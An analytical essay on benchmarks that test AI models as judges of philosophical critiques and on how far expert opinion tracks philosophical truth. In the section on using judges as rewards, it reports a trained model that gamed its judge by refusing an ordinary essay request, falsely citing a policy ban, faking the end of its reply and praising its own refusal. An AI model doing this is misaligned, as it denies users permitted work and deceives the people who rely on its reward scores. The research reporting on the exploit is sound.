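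The team shares the data only on request, so contamination is a much smaller problem than with the PhilPapers results. A model's training data may include the book that a position comes from, but probably not an expert's rating of the team's critique of that position. The main exceptions are the entries printed in the draft, including the one about Aunt Dahlia.

The 2025 draft scored the models against Cooper's ratings. A judge that guessed at random would get half the pairs wrong and have an error of 0.173, which implies that her ratings of two critiques typically differed by about twice that, or 0.35. Dividing a model's error by 0.35 gives the share of comparisons it got wrong, weighted by how far apart her two ratings were.

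| Judge | Ranking error | Weighted share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| o3 | 0.094 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 50% |

The margins of error are about ±0.02, so GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 could be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-4o is too large for that. Newer and larger models generally did better, although Cooper and colleagues worried that training models to please users might spoil their judgement.

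Extended reasoning made little difference. The draft compares ten pairs of judges in which only one judge reasons at length before answering. Some pairs use the same model with different settings, and others use sister models. The judge that reasoned at length had a lower error in six pairs, a higher error in three and the same error in one, and the average improvement was about 0.001. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train extended reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments. A simpler explanation may be that the standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so the other judges were also doing some reasoning.

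*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* offers a more direct comparison using a newer model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Its ranking error was 0.108 when it gave a rating immediately and 0.100 when it reasoned first. The gain is still small, and some of it may come from the reasoning condition's use of three attempts. A model can write a long analysis and still miss the point, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia, so these results don't show that careful thought is useless for judging philosophy.

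LMCA accounts for 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the team announced in August 2026. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated views are consistent, and DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, account for 20% each. Cooper and colleagues ran all the models at their maximum reasoning effort. As of 10 August, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (±2.1), on a scale where 0 is random guessing.

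That figure is an average across the index's benchmarks, not an LMCA score, and DTBench raises it because the best models are already near the ceiling there. If a model scored close to 100 on DTBench and between 50 and 90 on ACCoRD, an index score of 73.6 would imply an LMCA score between about 59 and 73.

Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues extend this trend to estimate loosely that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027, when models approach the highest score a perfect judge could expect. They put this agreement ceiling at about 85 instead of 100 because the human ratings are noisy.

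As a rough calculation, suppose each expert's rating is the sum of a judgement that all the raters share and a random error of her own. If a perfect judge's ratings correlate at 0.85 with one expert's, two experts' ratings would correlate at 0.85², or about 0.72, with each other. This "perfect" judge only reproduces what the raters have in common, including any shared blind spots. A model that scored well above 85 would probably have learned to predict the raters' individual quirks, unless the ceiling estimate was too low.

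### One main rater and her colleagues

For most of the dataset, the "expert rating" is Emery Cooper's. In the 2025 draft, she had rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, had rated 211. By August 2026, she had rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and Oesterheld had rated those 16. There were 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques, fewer than half, had more than one rater.

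Cooper's colleagues' ratings were closer to hers than GPT-5's were. On the 209 critiques that both she and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's custom loss against her first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other colleagues had each rated some of the same critiques as Cooper. Alexander Kastner's loss on his was 0.159, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5, and Chi Nguyen's on hers was 0.151, compared with 0.211. The loss of GPT-5, the best model of 2025, was therefore 30 to 50% higher than her colleagues'.

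These four work together and co-wrote the draft, so they probably share habits of argument and a sense of what counts as a decisive objection. A political philosopher outside the team might agree with Cooper less often, which would put the true agreement ceiling among specialists below 85. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about which intuitions to trust.

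To check the ratings, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two other people rated some of them. The group then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed. The raters' custom losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

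This comparison is somewhat biased in the humans' favor because their ratings contributed to the average and GPT-5's didn't. With four raters, each rater's distance from the average of the other three is a third greater than from the average of all four. The same correction applies only roughly to the ratings from before the discussion, but it would put the least accurate rater about level with GPT-5.

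Cooper's own first ratings were among the furthest from the group's final average, with a loss of 0.123. This may partly be because she didn't know which critiques were part of the check, while the others usually did, and because she had rated many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. Her loss fell to 0.077 when she rechecked her ratings before the discussion, which suggests that the ratings she hasn't rechecked contain a fair amount of avoidable error.

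In the wider dataset, Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best model judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it misses any that the models share. The corrections therefore tend to move her ratings closer to the models' and raise the models' scores. She could also see the models' verdicts when she rechecked the 52 critiques, although the team's impression was that the verdicts helped little compared with taking a second look.

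The way the team chose critiques lowers scores for models similar to its judges. The team had models write many critiques, asked its best model judges to rate them, and added those on which the judges disagreed, along with some the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. These critiques are unusually hard for similar models to rate correctly. The published figures don't show whether this outweighs the opposite effect of the rechecking.

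Models might also predict ratings from style. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by picking up on such differences. The rating form hides where a critique came from, but raters can often tell when a language model wrote it, so the same cues may influence them too. A program that used only length and style to predict ratings would be a useful baseline.

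### What the raters disagreed about

Most large disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Model-written critiques were especially hard to rate because they sometimes made a correct point and then continued in a way that suggested the author hadn't understood it. The raters then had to decide how much credit the point deserved. Ratings were also imprecise in the middle of the scale, where two raters who differed by less than 0.3 sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for it.

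After the discussion of the 52 critiques, three large disagreements remained. In one, each side found the other's interpretation implausible. Another was over a critique of the view that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can. The critique compares somebody born without legs to somebody whose government removes their legs right after birth. Both spend nearly their whole lives unable to walk, so according to the critique it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

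The raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and closer attention to the logic would not settle that. Cooper was the outlier, and she was the only rater for most of the dataset. If she alone had rated this critique too, a model that rated it 0.72 would have looked badly wrong even though it agreed with the other three experts.

In the third case, the position was that the state should give every residential district the same ethnic mix as the country, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The rubric gives no credit for a point that anyone who held the position would already have taken into account, and the raters disagreed about how far this applied to the right to choose one's home.

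Cooper and colleagues report that differences in intuition caused far less disagreement than differences in interpretation. This is encouraging for their premise, but we would also expect it from a group whose members already share many intuitions. Almost any group would disagree about interpretation, but it would disagree about whether thought experiments like the one about legs are persuasive only if it included people on both sides.

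### Counterexamples to definitions

Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied a narrower philosophical skill, with a different group of raters, in *The Counterexample Game*. They had language models propose and repair definitions of 20 everyday concepts. Daniel Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy revised the definition to handle it, and the cycle repeated.

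In one experiment, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the results. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, often because the models added lists of special cases, but its accuracy rating stopped improving after the second round. Opus judged 48% of the first counterexamples to be valid but only 9% of the last ones. When Opus played against itself for ten rounds, it judged 36% of its counterexamples valid. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made no real difference.

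The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students assessed 60 of the counterexamples Opus had produced in self-play to find out whether it was a reliable judge. A counterexample was valid if it showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow. On average, the human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%.

Five people each judged the 60 counterexamples, giving 300 human verdicts to compare with Opus's. Opus differed from the human in 108 cases, and in 96 of those it accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. Human raters agreed 47% of the time when Opus accepted a counterexample (84 of 180 verdicts) and 90% of the time when it rejected one (108 of 120).

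Drucker and Mahowald measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Humans and Opus gave the same verdict in 64% of cases. Two judges who accepted counterexamples at random, at the same rates as humans (32%) and Opus (60%), would agree 46% of the time (0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.40), so kappa is (0.64 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.33. The kappas between pairs of humans ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 and averaged 0.27. Opus therefore agreed with a typical rater slightly more than the raters agreed with one another, despite accepting almost twice as many counterexamples. Its kappa with the majority verdict was 0.42.

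Some cases were easy. Everyone agreed that a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself is a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. Everyone also agreed that a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away is not a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live close together, since two miles can count as close in the countryside.

Opus argued that children's make-believe is a game without fixed rules, and so a valid counterexample to a definition of "game" that required rules. It claimed that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call make-believe a game. Four of the five humans replied that make-believe without rules isn't a game. Under LMCA's rubric, Opus's appeal to psychologists and game theorists would not strengthen an argument, though how ordinary people use a word is surely relevant to what it means.

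The human raters often disagreed with each other too. One definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was making an accusation and the definition covered it. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong.

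The raters also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5. The correlations between pairs of human raters averaged 0.42, well below the roughly 0.72 implied by LMCA's agreement ceiling. The comparison is loose because all 60 counterexamples came from one model and probably varied less in quality than LMCA's critiques, which lowers correlations. But the gap also fits the suspicion that LMCA's raters agree so well partly because they are colleagues who worked out a detailed rubric together.

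Opus may have been lenient because it was judging its own work. All 60 counterexamples came from Opus 4.5, and the study doesn't include human verdicts on another model's counterexamples, which would show whether Opus is equally lenient with them. Opus also gave longer and more formal reasons than the humans, who wrote comments like "classic!" and "seems totally fine". A judge that can produce a respectable-sounding reason for almost any verdict may accept too many counterexamples.

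LMCA's published scores would largely fail to reveal this fault. A model could rate twice as many critiques favorably as the experts do and still rank them in the same order, which would give it a high correlation and a low ranking error. Researchers who used such a model to find flaws in new arguments would have to discard about half of the objections it rated favorably. The custom loss partly reflects these inflated ratings, but publishing the share of critiques that each model and each expert rates above 0.5 would show them more clearly.

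## What models learn when trained on expert ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert's overall rating of a critique. The model became much better at rating critiques it hadn't seen, but it isn't obvious what the model learned.

### Turning a rating into a training target

On LMCA, a model normally writes out its reasoning before it rates a critique, and the testers average its ratings over several attempts. The researchers would have needed the experts' written reasoning to train a model to reason as the experts do. But LMCA contains few comments from its raters, and explaining a verdict step by step takes much longer than giving one.

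The researchers therefore left the reasoning out. They asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and recorded the probability it gave each digit. The rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. A model that gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2 has rated the critique 6.7. The untrained Qwen lost little accuracy without the reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 lost somewhat more, with its ranking error rising from 0.050 to 0.065.

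The simplest target would treat the expert's digit as the only right answer. If the expert chose 5, it would penalise probability placed on 6 as heavily as probability placed on 0. Requiring only that the model's average be right would allow a model to rate a critique that deserves 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, as if the critique had to be either worthless or perfect.

The researchers used a bell curve centred on the expert's rating instead. If μ is that rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target probability for digit k is

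tₖ = exp(−(k − μ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(j − μ)²/2σ²)

With μ = 5 and, for illustration, σ = 1, the target gives 40% to 5, 24% each to 4 and 6, and 5% each to 3 and 7. Training minimises −Σ tₖ ln pₖ, where tₖ and pₖ are the target's and the model's probabilities for digit k. This is lowest when p equals t, for the same reason that the logarithmic score is proper. Training therefore rewards the model for spreading its probability over nearby digits. In contrast, the preference training that Shi and Haupt used on simulated philosophers pushed their model towards unanimity.

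The spread allows for the possibility that the same rater might have given a slightly different number on another day, but it doesn't represent disagreement between experts. Raters disagreed widely about the LMCA critique on the right to choose one's home, so an accurate target would have covered most of the scale, but a curve centred on one person's rating covers only the part near that rating.

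### How much the ratings improved

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained the model for three epochs, or passes through the training data. Its ranking error fell on all five test sets. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8. The trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both Anthropic models reasoned at length and had three attempts.

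Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers trained the model for twelve:

| Ranking error on one split | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run used only 262 training critiques instead of 343, because the researchers set some aside for validation. By the end, the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, with a measure of fit of 0.98, up from 0.20 after three epochs. A fit this close is normally a bad sign, because it means the model has memorised some of the rater's random errors, but its prediction error on unseen critiques kept falling, so it was evidently learning something more general too. This result comes from one run on one split, and it doesn't show that Qwen matches Opus 4.8, whose 0.050 comes from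 a separate evaluation.

Most of the improvement was on the worst critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. The untrained Qwen gave the model-written critiques an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. For the human-written ones, the figures were 0.62 and 10%. After training, it scored none of the 100 at 0.9 or higher.

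The fall from 29% to zero does not by itself show that the model learned to tell good critiques from bad ones. The average LMCA critique gets a low rating, so a model could learn from the training data to lower all its ratings, which would remove good critiques from the top of the scale along with bad ones. The ranking error is better evidence, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

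### Style or substance

One explanation is that the untrained model gave high ratings to fluent, confident prose, and training taught it to discount fluency and confidence. Since the model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, a model could improve its score this way without understanding any of the arguments better.

The 29% may also reflect how the team chose some of the critiques. It added some weak model-written ones because other models had overrated them, and Qwen may overrate them too, whatever their style. The researchers think this effect is fairly weak, since nobody picked the critiques for being overrated by Qwen in particular.

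To test whether the model had just memorised features of the wording, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions and Mandarin translations of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model on the rewrites. On the translations, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits after three epochs. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early, and they cite the improvement after twelve epochs. But they did the longer run on a split where the Mandarin ratings had already improved after three epochs, so the result doesn't show that more training would have helped on the two splits where the model did worse.

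These results rule out the crudest shortcut, in which the model learns that certain English phrases go with low ratings. They are weaker evidence against other shortcuts, because a faithful rewrite or translation usually preserves not just the argument but also the order of the points, the number of separate objections and the approximate length. A preference for long critiques, one of the shortcuts Cooper and colleagues warn about, would help the model predict ratings in either language.

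Before training, Qwen rated the rewritten critiques almost the same as the originals. If fluent prose had been raising its ratings, rewriting the critiques should have changed them, unless the rewrites were about as fluent as the originals. The similar ratings suggest that Qwen overrated weak critiques mainly because of what they claimed. The bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, that a premise about someone's belief "contains an 'ought'", sounds plausible however it is phrased. Training may have made the model less likely to accept objections like that, which would be a real improvement in judgement.

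A more direct test would be to take a strong critique and reverse the step that makes its argument work, changing as little else as possible. A judge that follows the argument should then give a much lower rating, while one that relies on length or structure should give about the same rating as before.

The researchers' main conclusion is that models can judge conceptual arguments better than they do with ordinary prompting. The small amount of data supports this. At two decimal places, 343 ratings contain at most about 2,300 bits, enough to store about 285 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model philosophy, so the model must have drawn mostly on what it already knew. But it is plenty to teach a few shortcuts, or a few of one rater's preferences.

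### One rater's preferences

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so her judgement largely determines what the model learns and whether it passes the test. For example, she was much less persuaded than her colleagues by the comparison between being born without legs and having the government take them. A model trained on her ratings might learn to give such comparisons less weight. That would improve its score on her other ratings, even if most experts thought its judgement had become worse.

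The researchers could partly check this with the ratings that Cooper's colleagues have given some of the same critiques. If training brings the model closer to her ratings but not to theirs, the model has learned her preferences. If it moves equally close to everyone's ratings, it has learned something the team shares, and only raters from outside the team could show whether other philosophers share it.

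It is also worth asking whether LMCA scores improve after any sort of extra training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be cautious with their own money and other resources, and used LMCA to check for side effects. They wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained a separate copy of each model to behave as if it always had one of them in its prompt. They report full LMCA results for two of Google's Gemma models, using the weighted average of absolute errors instead of the ranking error:

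| Average rating error | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (95% interval) | 0.355 (0.339–0.372) | 0.318 (0.301–0.335) |
| Twelve risk-averse versions | 0.341–0.357 | 0.310–0.324 |
| Unrelated character | 0.378 | 0.347 |

Risk-aversion training made no measurable difference. The only version that fell outside the original model's interval was a control trained to act like the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, and its ratings were worse on both models. Training for another purpose can therefore make a model's ratings worse, but there is no evidence here that it would improve them much. This makes it more likely that Qwen improved because of the expert ratings, although the two experiments used different models and training methods.

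### Using the ratings as a test and as a target

If a model predicts Cooper's ratings well without having trained on them, that is probably because it can judge arguments or has picked up some general cues to quality. A model trained on her ratings may also have learned her particular preferences. The same error of 0.053 would therefore be better evidence of philosophical ability in the first model than in the second.

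The trained model may still be the more useful of the two, for instance for sorting through many new critiques. The researchers could test whether its ability is more general by giving it a task with different experts and a different format, such as judging the counterexamples that Drucker and Mahowald's raters assessed. If training on LMCA also made it better at recognising valid counterexamples, a preference for Cooper's style of argument would be a poor explanation of the improvement.

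### When the judge becomes the reward

The researchers hope to use judges like theirs to train other models to argue. A second model would write critiques, the judge would rate them, and training would teach the second model to write the kinds that score well. The researchers expect "reward hacking", in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of writing better critiques, to be a major challenge.

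Selecting critiques by score favours those the judge overrates, even when the judge is accurate. Suppose the score is the critique's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, and that the score's correlation with quality is 0.85. Among the highest-scoring critiques, only 0.85², or 72%, of the score advantage over the average critique reflects quality, and the rest is error in their favour. Training a model to score well is riskier than selecting critiques, because the model can move towards kinds of text that were absent from the judge's training data and that the judge rates far too highly.

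No one seems to have published an attempt to train a writer against the LMCA judge. The closest experiment is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary user requests instead of philosophy. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored replies from 0 to 9 in place of a human expert. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen models to predict these scores without reasoning, then used the predictions to reward three other models. Each reward was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the Qwen model gave each one, which is the same kind of rating the LMCA judge produces.

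The largest of these judges agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of replies, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but it failed as a reward. Most of the writers eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their judges, while gpt-oss-120b gave their replies lower and lower scores. Using larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to replies from writers trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, which made these judges seem to work much better. But Liu and colleagues read the most successful writer's replies and found that it had learned a trick. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claimed that the platform's policy banned essays, marked a false end to its reply and then added a note praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b kept giving such replies high scores even after Liu and colleagues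 rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

A human expert would notice that exploit at once but might miss a subtler one, such as a well-written objection to a premise that the position doesn't need. The reasoning judges would also be hard to reproduce for LMCA, which has little written reasoning from its raters. Those judges led to high scores from gpt-oss-120b only when Liu and colleagues had trained them on that model's written reasoning as well as its scores.

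*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports an experiment on a closer subject, moral arguments. A small Gemma model wrote arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and then compared them in pairs, and its preferences served as the reward. The model was a reasonable judge at first. When it preferred the same argument regardless of order, it agreed with human raters 79% of the time, and 93% of the time where the raters' preference was strongest.

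Training mostly changed how the model wrote. It used "must" and "should" far more, and the share of hedged replies to posts asking for everyday advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Its verdicts on ambiguous moral choices depended less on the order of the options. But it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. These tests measure verdicts, so the model's arguments might still have improved. Even if they did, the experiment would be evidence against the hope that rewarding good arguments leads to good judgement.

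Stopping training early could limit the damage, but only if someone can tell when accuracy has peaked. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a writer's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall, and that the peak can't be identified without correct answers. Training the writer in debate with an opponent kept the judge's accuracy stable, but that experiment had correct answers to check against, which philosophy doesn't have.

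The nearest substitute is a steady supply of new expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues rate new critiques without an expert by showing a model their rubric and the rated critiques of the same position as examples. They find the results fairly accurate, but a writer trained against those ratings could learn to exploit them too. Experts would have to rate samples of the writer's work throughout training, without seeing the judge's scores, and training would have to stop when the judge's ratings rose but the experts' didn't. An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so rating 100 critiques at each of ten points in training would take one expert roughly 170 hours.

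## How good a guide expert opinion is to philosophical truth

A model that predicts specialists' opinions perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes. How much that matters depends on how often the specialists are right, which nobody can measure without already knowing the correct answers. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns whether philosophers' opinions converge over time and what makes them change.

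### Why a majority might be right

The obvious reason to defer to specialists is that they know the arguments. Someone new to the free will debate may find an objection to compatibilism decisive because she has never heard the standard reply, whereas a specialist knows that reply and several answers to it.

Another reason comes from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, which Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, applies to philosophers. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each judge has the same probability p of being right, and no judge's vote depends on another's. The probability that the majority is right is

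P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If p is above 0.5, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time will all be right with probability 0.216, and exactly two of them will be right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. With 101 such judges, the expected number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 judges are right, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number, so it is right about 98% of the time.

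The result depends heavily on the judges making their mistakes independently. Suppose that on three questions in ten they all rely on the same misleading intuition, which cuts their reliability from 60% to 40%. The majority is then right only about 2% of the time on those questions, and 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 69% of the time overall. Each judge is right 54% of the time on average. If 101 judges were right 54% of the time independently, the majority would be right about 79% of the time, and adding judges would push this towards 100%. With the shared error, adding judges can never push it past 70%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. We also can't identify those questions from the size of the majority, because the vote splits about 60:40 on every question.

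Real votes fit the simple version of the theorem badly. In 2009, 366 philosophers favoured Platonism about abstract objects and 351 favoured nominalism. If each were independently right with probability 0.6, every vote would multiply the odds for its side by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With even prior odds, the 15-vote lead would then make Platonism 1.5¹⁵, or about 440, times as likely as nominalism. In the broader 2020 survey, nominalism led by 686 to 629, which by the same reasoning would make it about ten billion times as likely as Platonism. A group of judges who were independently right 60% of the time wouldn't have split so evenly. Either philosophers are barely better than chance on this question, or large groups of them lean the same way for shared reasons.

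Smith doesn't think philosophers' influence on one another is the main problem. She cites work by David Estlund showing that Condorcet's result can still hold when a group has opinion leaders, because their influence has the same effect as making the group smaller. Philosophers read each other constantly, but she finds it implausible that many adopt a view just because somebody else holds it. That may be too generous, given one of her own examples, G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his peers at Oxford accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction, while most of his generation at Harvard rejected it. Presumably they all had arguments, but where they had studied was a good predictor of which arguments persuaded them.

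Smith's main objection is that the judges may be unreliable. People tend to look for, produce and evaluate evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, which psychologists call myside bias. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligent people show the bias about as much as anyone else, so she expects philosophers to show it too.

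If philosophers are biased enough toward the views they started with, the group's final opinion mostly reflects its initial one. Suppose 80% of philosophers keep their initial view and 20% switch sides, whichever view is true. If 60% began with the true view, 56% end with it (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If only 40% began with it, 44% end with it, so the majority is still wrong.

Smith concludes that, for many philosophical questions, agreement among philosophers gives no reason to think they are right. This seems too strong, because biased people can still respond a little to good arguments. Suppose 25% of those who start with the false view switch to the true one, and 15% of those who start with the true view switch the other way. A group that began evenly split would then end with 55% holding the true view, which is enough for the theorem to apply if their errors are independent. Smith's evidence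 doesn't rule out a difference of that size, but it doesn't show that there is one, and the case for deferring to philosophers depends on it.

She allows that agreement may be more informative on some questions than on others. Many people have convictions about God or the good life before they study philosophy, but few have any about modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Prior convictions are therefore less likely to bias answers to narrow technical questions, although students can still pick up strong views from their teachers.

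### Whether philosophers converge

If true views lost fewer supporters than false ones, opinion should gradually converge on the truth. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) argues that this has mostly not happened on the big questions, at least compared with mathematics and the natural sciences. He still considers it obvious that philosophy has made some progress.

In the 2009 survey, only one of the 30 leading views had more than 80% support, and 23 had less than 60%. To look at progress over a longer period, Chalmers compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. The mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 in 1900, and mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and they have come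 close on hardly any.

One objection is that philosophy does solve problems, but a field that starts producing answers, such as physics or psychology, becomes a separate science. Chalmers replies that this explains why philosophers haven't converged on the remaining questions, and so concedes that they haven't. The objection still matters for deference, because if philosophers hand over the questions that people learn to settle, then disagreement about the rest reflects which questions are left as much as it reflects the people working on them.

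Chalmers attributes the disagreement mainly to premises that opponents can reject with little damage to their position. Denying an axiom in mathematics, or a well-replicated observation in physics, does serious damage. But a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise and keep her view in a more complicated form. Arguments therefore tend to produce "sophisticated disagreement".

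He thinks philosophers have converged on some smaller points, especially negative ones. His standard example is that knowledge is more than justified true belief, because someone can have a justified belief that is true only by luck. But philosophers agree on even this less than he suggests. In the 2020 survey, 23.6% of those who answered chose "justified true belief" as the analysis of knowledge. Some may have meant that it is a good approximation, but they could have chosen "other analysis" or "no analysis" instead.

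Disagreement also limits how reliable philosophers can be, because the share who are right about a question can't exceed the share who hold its most popular answer. That share averaged about 65% across the 30 questions in 2009, excluding "other" responses. So even if the most popular answer were always correct, the average philosopher who took a side would be right only about 65% of the time.

According to *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, some theorists take the lack of convergence to show that most or all philosophers are unreliable. Since we can't tell who the exceptions are, they conclude that nobody's philosophical judgements are justified. This doesn't follow from the level of disagreement alone. A 65:35 split proves that at least 35% are wrong, but the other 65% may have reached their view by good reasoning. Chalmers also thinks that a sound argument can give one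 person knowledge even when her peers reject it.

Tests that use rated arguments rely on philosophers agreeing about an argument's quality even when they disagree about its conclusion. Chalmers thinks they often can agree, if a good argument needs only independently plausible premises and a chance of persuading someone undecided. Experts' ratings of that kind of quality could be a better guide to the truth than their votes on conclusions.

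### What changed between 2009 and 2020

The two PhilPapers surveys allow a short-term check on whether philosophers' views are converging. For 29 of the 30 repeated questions, Bourget and Chalmers list results from the 2009 departments alongside those from comparable departments in 2020. Among philosophers who chose a single standard answer, the leading view in 2009 had gained support by 2020 on 14 questions, lost support on 14, and stayed level on one. The average change was a gain of about 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

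Some individual questions moved more than this:

| Question | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Classical 51.6%, non-classical 15.4%, other 33.0% | Classical 39.8%, non-classical 17.0%, other 43.2% |
| Do the standards for "knowing" vary with context? | Yes 40.1%, no 31.1%, other 28.8% | Yes 42.4%, no 21.0%, other 36.6% |
| Are laws of nature more than regularities? | Yes 57.1%, no 24.7%, other 18.2% | Yes 48.3%, no 24.4%, other 27.3% |
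| Aesthetic value | Objective 41.0%, subjective 34.5%, other 24.5% | Objective 37.8%, subjective 38.1%, other 24.1% |
| Does a sincere moral judgement always motivate? | Yes 34.9%, no 29.8%, other 35.3% | Yes 29.6%, no 33.2%, other 37.2% |

In each of the first three rows, one answer lost about ten points, mostly to "other" rather than to its rivals. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers, and the comparison counts anyone who did so as "other", so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that philosophers became less certain. The last two rows show the only two questions on which the leading view changed. The response rate also fell from 47% to 27% at the comparable departments, so some of the movement may come from differences in who replied.

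Among the people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But a swing measures only the net change. If 20 compatibilists gave up the view and 20 other philosophers adopted it, the swing would be zero even though 40 people had changed their minds.

Some of the change came from new staff rather than from philosophers changing their minds. Belief in a priori knowledge rose from 71.1% to 74.8% across the departments but fell from 73.9% to 71.5% among the people who took both surveys. Younger philosophers may have been persuaded by better arguments as students, or may simply have had different teachers.

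### The order of the questions

The largest change among people who took both surveys was on the trolley problem. Support for diverting the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and support for leaving it alone rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. These philosophers may have reconsidered the ethics of killing one person to save five. Another possible explanation is that the 2020 survey added the footbridge case, and philosophers who see that case first are less willing to divert the trolley.

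Psychologists and philosophers had known for years that the order in which people read moral scenarios can affect their judgements. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The pairs covered trolley cases, whether harming is worse than failing to prevent harm, and whether people deserve more blame when bad luck makes their actions turn out worse. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the comparison groups, and philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no less affected. The order even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, though one might expect these to be the steadiest part of a philosopher's view.

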